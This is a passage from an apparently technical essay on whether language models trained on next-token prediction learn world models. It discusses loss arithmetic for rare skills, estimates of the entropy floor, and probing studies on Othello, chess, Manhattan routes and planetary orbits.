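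This conclusion only limits how often a predictor's probabilities can ignore a difference. As with causal states, the probabilities can reflect the difference without the predictor forming a compact summary of the situation. The conclusion also limits confusions only in proportion to how often they matter, so the 20-bit table can lack the parity rule with almost no increase in loss.

Training on text provides no counterpart to the assumption that Yamin and colleagues make about every environment. A network could predict most kinds of document almost perfectly and a rare kind very badly, with little effect on its average loss. With an average excess loss of 0.1 nats, at most one position in ten can have an expected excess of a nat or more, but the average doesn't determine which positions those are. Users may also choose prompts that are rare in the model's training text. A single prompt,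 a 0 followed by twenty-one 1s, exposes the weakness of the 20-bit table, although the table predicts more than 99.9 percent of the source's bits as well as any predictor could.

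## How much of the loss depends on understanding?

A model with a low average loss can still predict badly in rare situations, and the situations that call for understanding may be rare. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, Gwern Branwen draws the more hopeful conclusion that once a model has learned everything common and easy, only understanding can lower its loss much further.

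### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Gwern gives a rough loss for each stage of training. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict a byte of text, which is about one character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space comes every five characters or so, lowers this to about 5 bits. Learning which words exist and how punctuation works lowers it to 3 or 4 bits, though samples from the model are still gibberish. The loss falls below 3 bits as the model learns which words tend to occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington". At about 2 bits, it can write "Jefferson was President after Washington", but it occasionally reverses the order.

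After that, mistakes add little to the loss. One of Gwern's examples is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things like ice cream. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" has one bit more loss on this sentence than a model that is sure of the right pronoun. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Gwern's figure of under 0.02. Gwern estimates that later mistakes, such as describing somebody in a story as alive and ten sentences later as dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

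He estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought the model was more than 0.4 bits worse. He wrote that "the last bits are deepest", and thought this gap contained everything the model failed to grasp, such as that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, or what a dozen schemers at a dinner party want from each other.

There is some evidence for the order in which parts of the loss fall during training. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tracked a model with 1.7 billion parameters as it trained. Its predictions from short stretches of text soon came close to their final quality, while its use of text thousands of characters back improved much more slowly. But using distant text can require very little understanding, as when a model repeats a surname from three pages earlier.

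Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because it felt too much like a magic trick. He worried that there might not be enough text in the world to teach a model subtle things, or that the models might have to be impossibly large. A network might also learn only surface patterns and literal facts, and never learn to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the approach worked.

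He also asked how anyone could deny that a model with a loss below 0.7 bits per character understands everything. Models have since achieved lower losses, at least on some text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports 0.334 nats per byte, or 0.48 bits per byte, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The comparison is loose, since the human figure comes from other text and much shorter contexts. Still, even small models predict tokens better than people do, so there is little reason to think that a model begins to understand when its loss reaches the human level.

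### What a rare skill is worth

A model can gain a large new ability while its loss barely improves. Suppose that being able to check a step in a proof matters at one token in 10,000 and saves 2 bits there. This skill lowers the average loss by 0.0002 bits per token, so a model with a loss of 2.5 bits would go to 2.4998. Nobody who looked only at the loss would notice, although mathematicians might find the new model far more useful.

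The same arithmetic is also a reason not to infer from a low loss that a model can check proofs. Suppose a 40-token copyright notice appears once in every 50,000 tokens, and a model learns it well enough to save a quarter of a bit on each of the notice's tokens. That saves 10 bits per 50,000 tokens, which is also 0.0002 bits per token. If two models differ only in that one has learned the notice and the other has learned to check proofs, they have the same loss.

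Checking proofs can still be worth learning, because a saving of 0.0002 bits per token adds up to 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, over a trillion tokens. The bounded ideal predictor of Finzi and colleagues minimises the length of the program plus the loss on the data. For that trillion tokens, it would include a proof-checking program that ran fast enough and took up less than 25 megabytes. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to produce the skill, because it has to build it from scattered examples while more common patterns account for most of the changes to the parameters.

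The figure of one in 10,000 also depends on the corpus. If developers put ten times as many proofs into the training text, the same skill reduces the average loss by ten times as much. So how late a skill appears in Gwern's descent depends partly on what text the developers collected.

### Skills in order of use

In 2023, Michaud, Liu and colleagues turned a similar picture into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that what a network can learn consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns them in order of how often they are useful. Let the k-th most useful skill matter at a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α), and let every skill save the same amount where it applies. A network with the first n skills then has

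excess loss ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^−(1+α) ≈ n^−α/α.

So the average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill abruptly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial set of tasks, some much more common than others, in which a network had to determine whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The network learned most tasks abruptly, and the common ones first, while its average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly as the models got larger, while on others it fell gradually, perhaps because several skills help to predict them.

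If the theory is right, each of the later skills reduces the loss very little. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* finds that the excess loss of the Pythia models is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.191. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the parameters, as Michaud and colleagues assume, halving the excess loss takes about 38 times as many skills.

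*Effective Frontiers* (2026) similarly divides the excess loss into contributions from separate patterns, and describes learning as a frontier that moves into a long tail of increasingly rare patterns. Both theories assume this long tail, so the smooth curves they produce are weak evidence that skills are separate.

Models that differ only in the random numbers used in training offer a more direct hint. If they missed different things, averaging their predictions would remove much of their excess loss. For three models with 9.7 billion parameters, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* estimates that averaging a large number of such models would remove at most about 14 percent of it, so the models mostly miss the same things. We would expect this if they learn the same things in much the same order, but their size could also be what limits them.

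The theory suggests a weaker reading of Gwern's slogan. If networks learn skills in order of how often they are used, the last bits of improvement come from the rarest skills, which need not be deep. These include the reasoning Gwern had in mind, but also recalling the names of minor footballers and the layout of obscure web forms. Gwern raised this worry himself when he wondered whether a model would just go on absorbing facts.

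### How much is left to learn?

Further skills can lower a model's loss only as far as the entropy floor, which nobody can observe for ordinary writing. Estimates of it go back to Shannon's guessing game, which suggested about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if 26 letters and the space were equally likely. A language model can now do the guessing. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token, also about 1 bit per character. However, a model's loss is only an upper bound on the floor, and a better model would give a lower figure.

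Zhong and colleagues also tried a calculation that doesn't use a model's probabilities. They imagined randomly dividing a text into at most four parts, then dividing each part the same way until only single tokens remained. The entropy of all these divisions is about 2.5 nats per token. This is strikingly close to the estimate from a model's probabilities, but the divisions don't determine any of the words, so it isn't clear why the two numbers should agree.

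Researchers estimate a floor below the loss of every existing model by fitting a scaling law, such as the Chinchilla formula, to the losses of models of different sizes and extrapolating to its constant term, E. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) gives the newest estimate, 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits) for web text collected in August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range matches the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so the estimate doesn't rule out that this model has almost nothing left to learn about such text. The paper calls uncertainty about the floor its most important limitation.

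Such estimates depend heavily on the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the exponent on model size changed by nearly a factor of two. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) gets a substantial floor from the Chinchilla formula and a floor near zero from the Farseer formula. Plotting the excess loss directly would be a good check, but it requires a very accurate value of E, which usually comes from the same fit.

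*Scaling Laws for Code* defends the lower figure on the grounds that a long enough prefix occurs only once in a corpus and has only one continuation there, so the conditional entropy of what follows is zero. This is true of the corpus but not of the source. A memorised lookup table can get below the floor on its training text for the same reason.

Longer context may lower the floor too. Shannon thought more context stopped helping after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although the loss on poetry did seem to plateau. The November 2026 estimate comes from passages of at most 1,024 tokens, so the floor for whole books could be lower.

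Even with these reservations, we can compare the remaining gap with the value of a rare skill. DeepSeek's loss is about 0.016 nats per byte above the central estimate of the floor. At 4.7 bytes per token, this is 0.11 bits per token, enough for about 560 skills worth 0.0002 bits each. The gap would fit about 2,500 such skills if the floor is at the low end of its range, and none if it is at the high end. The uncertainty about the floor is thus thousands of times larger than the value of any such skill, so no estimate of this kind can show whether a model still lacks one.

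A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens it gives a 70 percent probability come next 70 percent of the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* shows that a fully calibrated model's excess loss is exactly the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction misses. Correcting the confidence of 45 public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34 percent, so most of their excess loss is probably missed information. Using that information could require understanding, as with a clue to the murderer, or only familiarity with stock phrases, as with the usual wording of a cookie notice.

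### What three heuristics explain

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how much of a model's behaviour simple statistics can account for. They used 1,418 snapshots taken during the training of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures other than the transformer. The test words came from web sentences that were not in the training data.

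A weighted sum of just three quantities explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the probability that a model gave each word. The quantities were how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the earlier words.

The 98 percent comes from early in training, when the models had learned little beyond word frequencies, so it is weaker evidence against the ideal-predictor argument than it first appears. The peak was between 86 and 98 percent, depending on the model. The share then fell sharply, and furthest in the largest Pythia models, although it never dropped below half. Michaelov and colleagues note that those models were beginning to beat smaller ones on standard tests in the same phase of training. They suggest that the larger models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

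Heuristics could also explain a high share of the variance in a model with a lot of ability. Suppose the logarithms of the probabilities have a standard deviation of 4 bits, and so a variance of 16. A skill that changes them by 2 bits at one word in 10,000 contributes only about 0.0004 to that variance. The heuristics leave 2 percent of the variance unexplained, or 0.32, which is enough for 800 such skills. Even an ideal predictor's probabilities would correlate with the heuristics, since common words are common because they fit so many situations. Still, the study does show that ordinary text gives a model few occasions to display anything beyond the heuristics.

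### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Two models with the same loss can have learned different things. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using networks trained to predict a missing word rather than the next word. The text came from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats.

They trained one transformer normally and a second with an extra objective, designed to make its internal activity less useful for other tasks while keeping its predictions good. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. They then trained simple classifiers to read a grammatical category from each network's activity. The classifiers were 89.9 percent accurate on the normal network and 83.1 percent accurate on the second. On a lookup table that held the correct probabilities, and so had the lowest possible loss, accuracy was only 71.2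 percent.

Even without sabotage, accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias. Among solutions with the lowest loss, training tends towards those where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly, and these solutions also turned out to be the most useful for other tasks.

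So the loss didn't require the richer internal activity, but ordinary training produced it anyway. This supports the conclusion of the ideal-predictor argument but weakens the argument itself, because the inductive bias explains activity that the loss was supposed to explain. However, the experiment measured what a classifier could read from the networks, not what the networks could do unaided. It also used simplified text, on which the networks came much closer to the floor than we can assume models of real language do.

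Within a single training recipe, the loss is a much better guide. In 2024, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on a range of tests, whatever their size. On some tests, including exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2 nats per token, and then rose.

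These results are consistent with each other if models trained in the same way learn things in a similar order. The loss then indicates how far through that order a model is, which is why it predicts test scores so well. The sabotaged network had departed from the usual order, so its loss no longer indicated much about what it had learned. Nearly all of the fall in loss to the 2.2-nat threshold may have come from other things the models were learning at the same time, so the threshold doesn't show that school mathematics accounts for much of the loss. The threshold would also be different with a different corpus or tokenizer.

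### Mistakes that the objective predicts

If networks learn what is common first, their training objective should help predict where they go wrong. In 2023, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this idea in *Embers of Autoregression*. They predicted that language models would do better when a task is common on the internet and when the correct answer is likely text, even if only one answer is correct.

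One of their tasks was to decode messages in which each letter stood for the letter 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51 percent right when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with shifts of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts that require the same procedure.

A sensible predictor with an unreliable decoder would make the same mistakes. Suppose the decoding favours the correct but odd message over an ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary message is 1,000 times more likely to occur in text. The odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If the decoding were perfect, the probability of the message would make no difference. GPT-4 could therefore decode to some extent, but not reliably. Encoded messages are a tiny fraction of the web, so we would expect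 roughly this from the arithmetic of rare skills.

Working step by step reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 write out its reasoning on these ciphers. Its accuracy still ranged from 26 to 70 percent, depending on how probable the answer was. A later study by McCoy and colleagues tested o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. All these models were trained further after pretraining, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

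### One mechanism, many contexts

The arithmetic so far has counted what each skill saves in only one kind of context, which may understate the value of general abilities. Keeping track of which characters are alive helps to predict who speaks next, which tense a verb takes, how a widow reacts to a letter and who inherits the house. If it saves 2 bits in each of 50 kinds of context, and each kind accounts for one token in 10,000, the total is 0.01 bits per token, fifty times the saving from one kind. A shared mechanism can also learn from examples of all 50 kinds, while a separate rule for each kind would have to learn from that kind alone. *The Scaling Hypothesis* relies on the same advantage in its conjecture about why networks learn to add instead of memorising sums.

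This is a good reply to the claim that understanding reduces the loss too little to be worth learning. But we should count only how much the mechanism reduces the loss beyond what the network's existing, simpler rules achieve. If checking for the word "funeral" a few sentences back gives nine tenths of the 0.01-bit reduction, keeping track of who is alive adds only 0.001 bits. Simple rules like this are also easier to find, so a network will often learn them first.

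The ciphers are an example of incomplete sharing. A single rule covers every shift of the alphabet, and a network that had learned it should be about equally good at every shift, but GPT-4 was best at the shift that people use most.

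## Do models trained on games, maps and orbits learn the process behind the data?

Games, street maps and planetary orbits make cleaner tests than GPT-4's cipher decoding, which is hard to explain because nobody can list everything in the training text that might have helped. Researchers can specify the process that generated the data and calculate its true state at every token, so they know what a world model would have to contain. They can also test a network in situations that never occurred in training, where a general rule and a shortcut give different predictions.

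### Board games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares the players chose, so working out which moves are legal requires reconstructing the discs' colours from the whole sequence.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million records of Othello games with random legal moves. The network had one token for each playable square and received no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. In new games, its most likely next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another one without any games that began with one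 particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's internal activity. At best, a two-layer probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. They also adjusted the activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, without changing the record of moves, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mistakes per position fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A table of stored games has no entries for such boards, so this is good evidence that the network computes legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

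A two-layer probe can do some calculation of its own, however, and linear probes had error rates above 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for ownership classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent for a linear probe for colour. Adding a simple vector to the activity in each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation, and it reduced the mistakes per position from 2.72 to 0.10. A disc's owner is not a linear function of the list of moves, so the linear probe can't have computed it by itself.

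Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board, which would not happen if it always derived its moves from that board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use simpler cues, such as whether a player's discs surround an empty square. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these endgames, which suggests that the network uses both a world model and shortcuts.

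The internal board seems to appear in more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. Using a method that needs no labelled boards, they recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features.

Random games are artificial, but human games had given worse results. A network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games made illegal moves 5.17 percent of the time, and their best probe got 9.4 percent of the board squares wrong. They had only about 140,000 such games, which may have been too few. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, therefore turned to chess and trained networks on 16 million games that people had played online.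 The larger network, with 50 million parameters, predicted the game records one character at a time and made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent on an untrained network. Karvonen then intervened on the internal board by deleting a piece that the network was about to move. After the deletion, 92 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 41 percent when the internal board was left unchanged.

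The chess network also represented the skill of the players whose moves it was predicting, as the ideal-predictor argument would lead us to expect, since skill affects the next move. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. Karvonen then subtracted the average activity in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games, and added the difference to the network's activity while it played a weak version of Stockfish. In games that began with twenty random moves, its win rate rose from 17 to 43 percent. Karvonen suggests that without this change the network predicts the moves of weak players, because strong players don't produce such openings.

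### A street map that fails after detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest in simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. All three gave a possible next turn almost 100 percent of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases. The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time.

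Predicting legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players keep filling seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 tracks nothing, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full. Like the 20-bit table described earlier, it fails only when the correct prediction depends on state it doesn't track.

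They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are possible from there on. Causal states are based on the same idea, but they compare how probable continuations are instead of which ones are possible. The researchers sampled 30 of the network's continuations of one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1 percent after the other route. The networks trained on shortest routes, simulated traffic and random routes passed in 10, 5 and 50 percent of cases, respectively.

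This test is strict because a pair fails if there is one disagreement anywhere in its 30 continuations. If the continuations averaged 40 turns, half the pairs would fail with independent disagreements at only about one turn in 1,700. A model with a nearly correct map could therefore score 50 percent.

But the network's errors don't look like occasional slips. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that the third network's routes implied, adding false streets only where the real streets couldn't account for a route. Their map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

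They also tested detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random turn that still left a way to the destination. They did the same in Othello with random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of routes or games that stayed valid throughout.

| Training data | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
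| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello, championship games | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

Networks apparently learn more about the rules from random data than from purposeful data. The amount of data is part of the explanation in Othello, where the random games outnumbered the championship games by more than a hundred to one. It can't be the whole explanation in Manhattan, where the network trained on simulated traffic had ten times as many routes as the network trained on shortest routes but handled detours no better. Random routes include bad turns that a driver looking for the shortest way would never make, so only the network trained on random routes had practice in continuing after them.

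Even an ideal predictor of shortest routes might fail after a detour. Zero excess loss determines its probabilities only after partial routes that the source can produce, and a shortest route never contains a wrong turn. The detour results therefore count against inferring that a network that predicts trips through a city must have learned the city's map, but not against the claim that predicting a source well requires modelling that source.

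### The inductive bias probe

A network might represent the right state and still not use it on new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an "inductive bias probe". They fine-tune the network (train it further) on a few examples of a new task in which the right answer depends only on the state of the world. They repeat this with many such tasks and examine how the network generalises. Unlike the probes described so far, this one doesn't read the network's internal activity.

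For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and collected its labels for other sequences. They repeated this 100 times. A network that generalises by board should give two sequences the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and its labels for sequences that lead to different boards should agree no more often than chance. They score each of these two properties on a scale where 1 is perfect.

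A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network more likely to generalise by board. Networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. One network, fine-tuned to output the whole board, often produced a board with some discs wrong but the correct set of legal moves.

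These results are compatible with the interventions of Li and colleagues, which showed that a network uses an internal board to predict moves. Fine-tuning changes the network, and the network can fit a hundred random labels in many ways, some of them easier than using the board. But the results show that a network can use a world model for one task without using it for the next.

### Orbits without Newton's law

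The best-known test of Vafa and colleagues concerns planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did so with an R² above 0.9999. According to Newton, the force between the sun and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, giving it the true values at 1 percent of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. A simple method that received the true state instead of the network's activity did well with the same examples.

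They then fine-tuned the network on thousands of other solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples they found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The variation between samples suggests that no single law lay behind the predictions. The formula doesn't show that the network computes cosines of masses, because it is only the best short description of some bad predictions.

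One objection to this test is that a perfect predictor of the positions wouldn't need to represent a planet's mass, even though the force on the planet is proportional to it. The simulated planets don't attract each other, and the sun is so much heavier that a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the effect of its mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formula they got from it, m₁ × e^(−r), was still wrong.

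### Kepler or Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied that the network had failed for fixable reasons. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 strips, each about a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the sun, and given every strip its own token. The tokens' internal vectors are unrelated when training starts, so a network has to learn from the data which strips are neighbours.

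Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the positions of the coordinate tokens only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's vector had an R² of 0.86, and the vectors for the points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds instead of a circle. A network that represents distances inaccurately can hardly apply a law that depends on the square of the distance. Dividing space into fewer strips would have helped. In experiments with simple waves, the error of the learned map grew with the number of strips to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15, so doubling the number of strips requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

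They then gave networks the coordinates as plain numbers, in a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun. When a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors now built up, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training mostly fixed this, and the networks then predicted better than those that used tokens.

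Even so, Newton's law appeared only after Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the number of earlier positions available to the network. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The researchers describe the first network as fitting a curve to all the earlier positions and extending it, as Kepler did, and the second as calculating a force from the latest positions, as Newton did.

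It is easy to see why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

The acceleration is the force per unit of mass, and it is the only term that requires more than simple arithmetic. A linear probe could recover the acceleration along each axis by combining the two positions with the predicted one, whether or not the network had calculated a force as a separate step. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and didn't test the force by intervention. The probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is harder because it isn't a linear function of these positions.

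We can't use the theorem about causal states to choose between Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit. If we know the sun's mass, we can calculate a planet's position and velocity from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa, so either description contains everything a perfect predictor needs. The difference would matter if a second planet passed close by, because Newton's method could handle this by adding another force, while the old ellipse would be wrong. But the loss on undisturbed orbits doesn't depend on whether a network could handle such an event, and the network with the longer context predicted better.

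The same training objective is therefore compatible with quite different mechanisms, and inductive bias determines which of them training finds. In this case, the format of the coordinates and the length of the context determined whether the model merely fitted curves or learned something closer to the physical laws behind the data.

### Information with no use for the next token

Many discs on an Othello board have no effect on which moves are legal next. A network could ignore these discs without making its next prediction any worse, but probes still find them in its activity. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by dividing the training signal into three parts.

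- The direct signal comes from the prediction of move 21. It favours representing the disc only if the disc affects which moves are legal then.
- The pre-cached signal comes from later predictions, such as that of move 30, which can draw on the network's internal activity after move 20.
- The shared signal arises because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If training at other positions improves the computation of that square, the network will also carry out the improved computation after move 20.

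Rofin and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks by blocking the pre-cached and shared signals. In one task, a sequence began with ten random tokens and continued with whichever tokens had most often followed "A" among those ten. During the random part, recording that the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the next one. Probes for this information did much worse when the researchers blocked either signal. Without the pre-cached signal, a two-layer network couldn't learn the task at all.

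For Othello, they retrained a network on the same data in the same order and measured how strongly each signal pushed it towards its final representation of each square. The direct signal was clearly positive for squares that affected the legal moves and indistinguishable from zero for the others. The pre-cached and shared signals were positive even for squares with no effect on the next move. Probes recovered these squares less accurately than those that affected the legal moves, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

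This largely explains why the evidence on Othello is mixed. The network learns the whole board, but it learns best the part that matters for the next move, so it tends to confuse boards with the same legal moves. This doesn't explain why the network trained on championship games failed after detours, since Rofin and colleagues trained their network on random games.

They found a similar pattern in small models trained on children's stories. Blocking the pre-cached signal raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech did about as well as before. A word's grammatical role helps predict the next token, so the direct signal is enough for the model to learn it. The pre-cached signal contributed more to a representation of how far the story had progressed. In Gemma 2, the researchers compared each internal feature's effect on the next token with its effect on later ones. Features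 with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were more often related to code and other formal text.

### Changing the objective

If next-token prediction doesn't determine the mechanism, a different objective might lead to a better one. The Manhattan map has become a standard test of this. Teoh and colleagues first trained an ordinary transformer on the random routes for six passes over the data instead of one. It scored 65 percent on the test with two routes to the same intersection, up from 50 percent in the original experiment. When random detours replaced 75 percent of its choices, 85 percent of its routes were valid, up from 74 percent. So some of the incoherence had come from too little training. Training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token raised these figures to 71 and 95 percent.

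In the same experiments, training models to predict several tokens ahead raised the share of valid routes after detours to 95 percent but left the score on the two-route test at 64 percent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk of this method. Suppose a network trains on two paths, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. If it must also predict two steps ahead, it learns that both C and D lead to E. In a minimal linear model, this also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Zhong and colleagues reduced such illegal shortcuts by also training the network's predictions of its future internal states to match the actual ones.

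In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (September 2026), Detkov and Thomson tested whether networks learn rules that connect separate facts. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and actions that move from one state to another. In one world, the action "right" always undoes "left". They left out 5 percent of the moves, each of which follows from the rule and the remaining moves. If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from 1 to 2.

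Transformers, recurrent networks and other architectures trained to predict each next state learned the moves in their data but did no better than chance on moves left out of it. A table of the observed moves would get the same training loss as the rule, so nothing in the objective favoured the rule. Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the intermediate states, so the network had to work out the result of two actions in a row. Accuracy on the missing moves rose to 96 percent on average for three kinds of rule. Both methods failed on a fourth kind, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

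The improvement also had limits. A transformer trained on pairs of actions got a missing move right 95 percent of the time when the move followed directly from the observed ones, but 49 percent of the time when another missing move had to be worked out first. Training on sequences of four actions raised the second figure to 95 percent.

### How far do these results carry over to text?

All these sources are much narrower than human writing, which could mislead us in either direction. An Othello record comes from a single process, and nearly every prediction depends on the board, so a network of modest size can use all its parameters to track it. In ordinary text, as with the rare skills discussed earlier, tracking any one situation may reduce the loss very little. Success in Othello may therefore make world models seem easier to learn than they are.

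The failures may be just as unrepresentative. The shortest-route network's training data had no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn, whereas ordinary text is full of mistakes, corrections and changes of plan. The orbit network was trained only on orbits, but the web contains Newton's law itself and worked problems about falling apples, tides and satellites, all of which that one law would help to predict. If the networks trained on random routes and random games were robust because their data were varied, text has an advantage over most of these toy datasets.

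But variety doesn't guarantee that a model will connect facts. Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned existing language models with up to 4 billion parameters on statements about 512 people with invented names. Models that received sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" averaged 1 percent accuracy on omitted facts that followed from the others. Models that received the same information worded as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" got 73 percent of the missing grandparents right. Neither wording taught the models to infer that Dana is Ines's child, although their earlier training text must have contained many examples of parents and children. The researchers traced part of this failure to families with several children, where knowing that someone is Ines's child doesn't determine who it is. In a separate artificial world where every parent had one child, a transformer trained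 with hidden intermediate states got 99 percent of such inferences right, but its accuracy fell to 63 percent when there was a one-in-ten chance of a second child.

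## What do large language models represent of the world and of the people who write?

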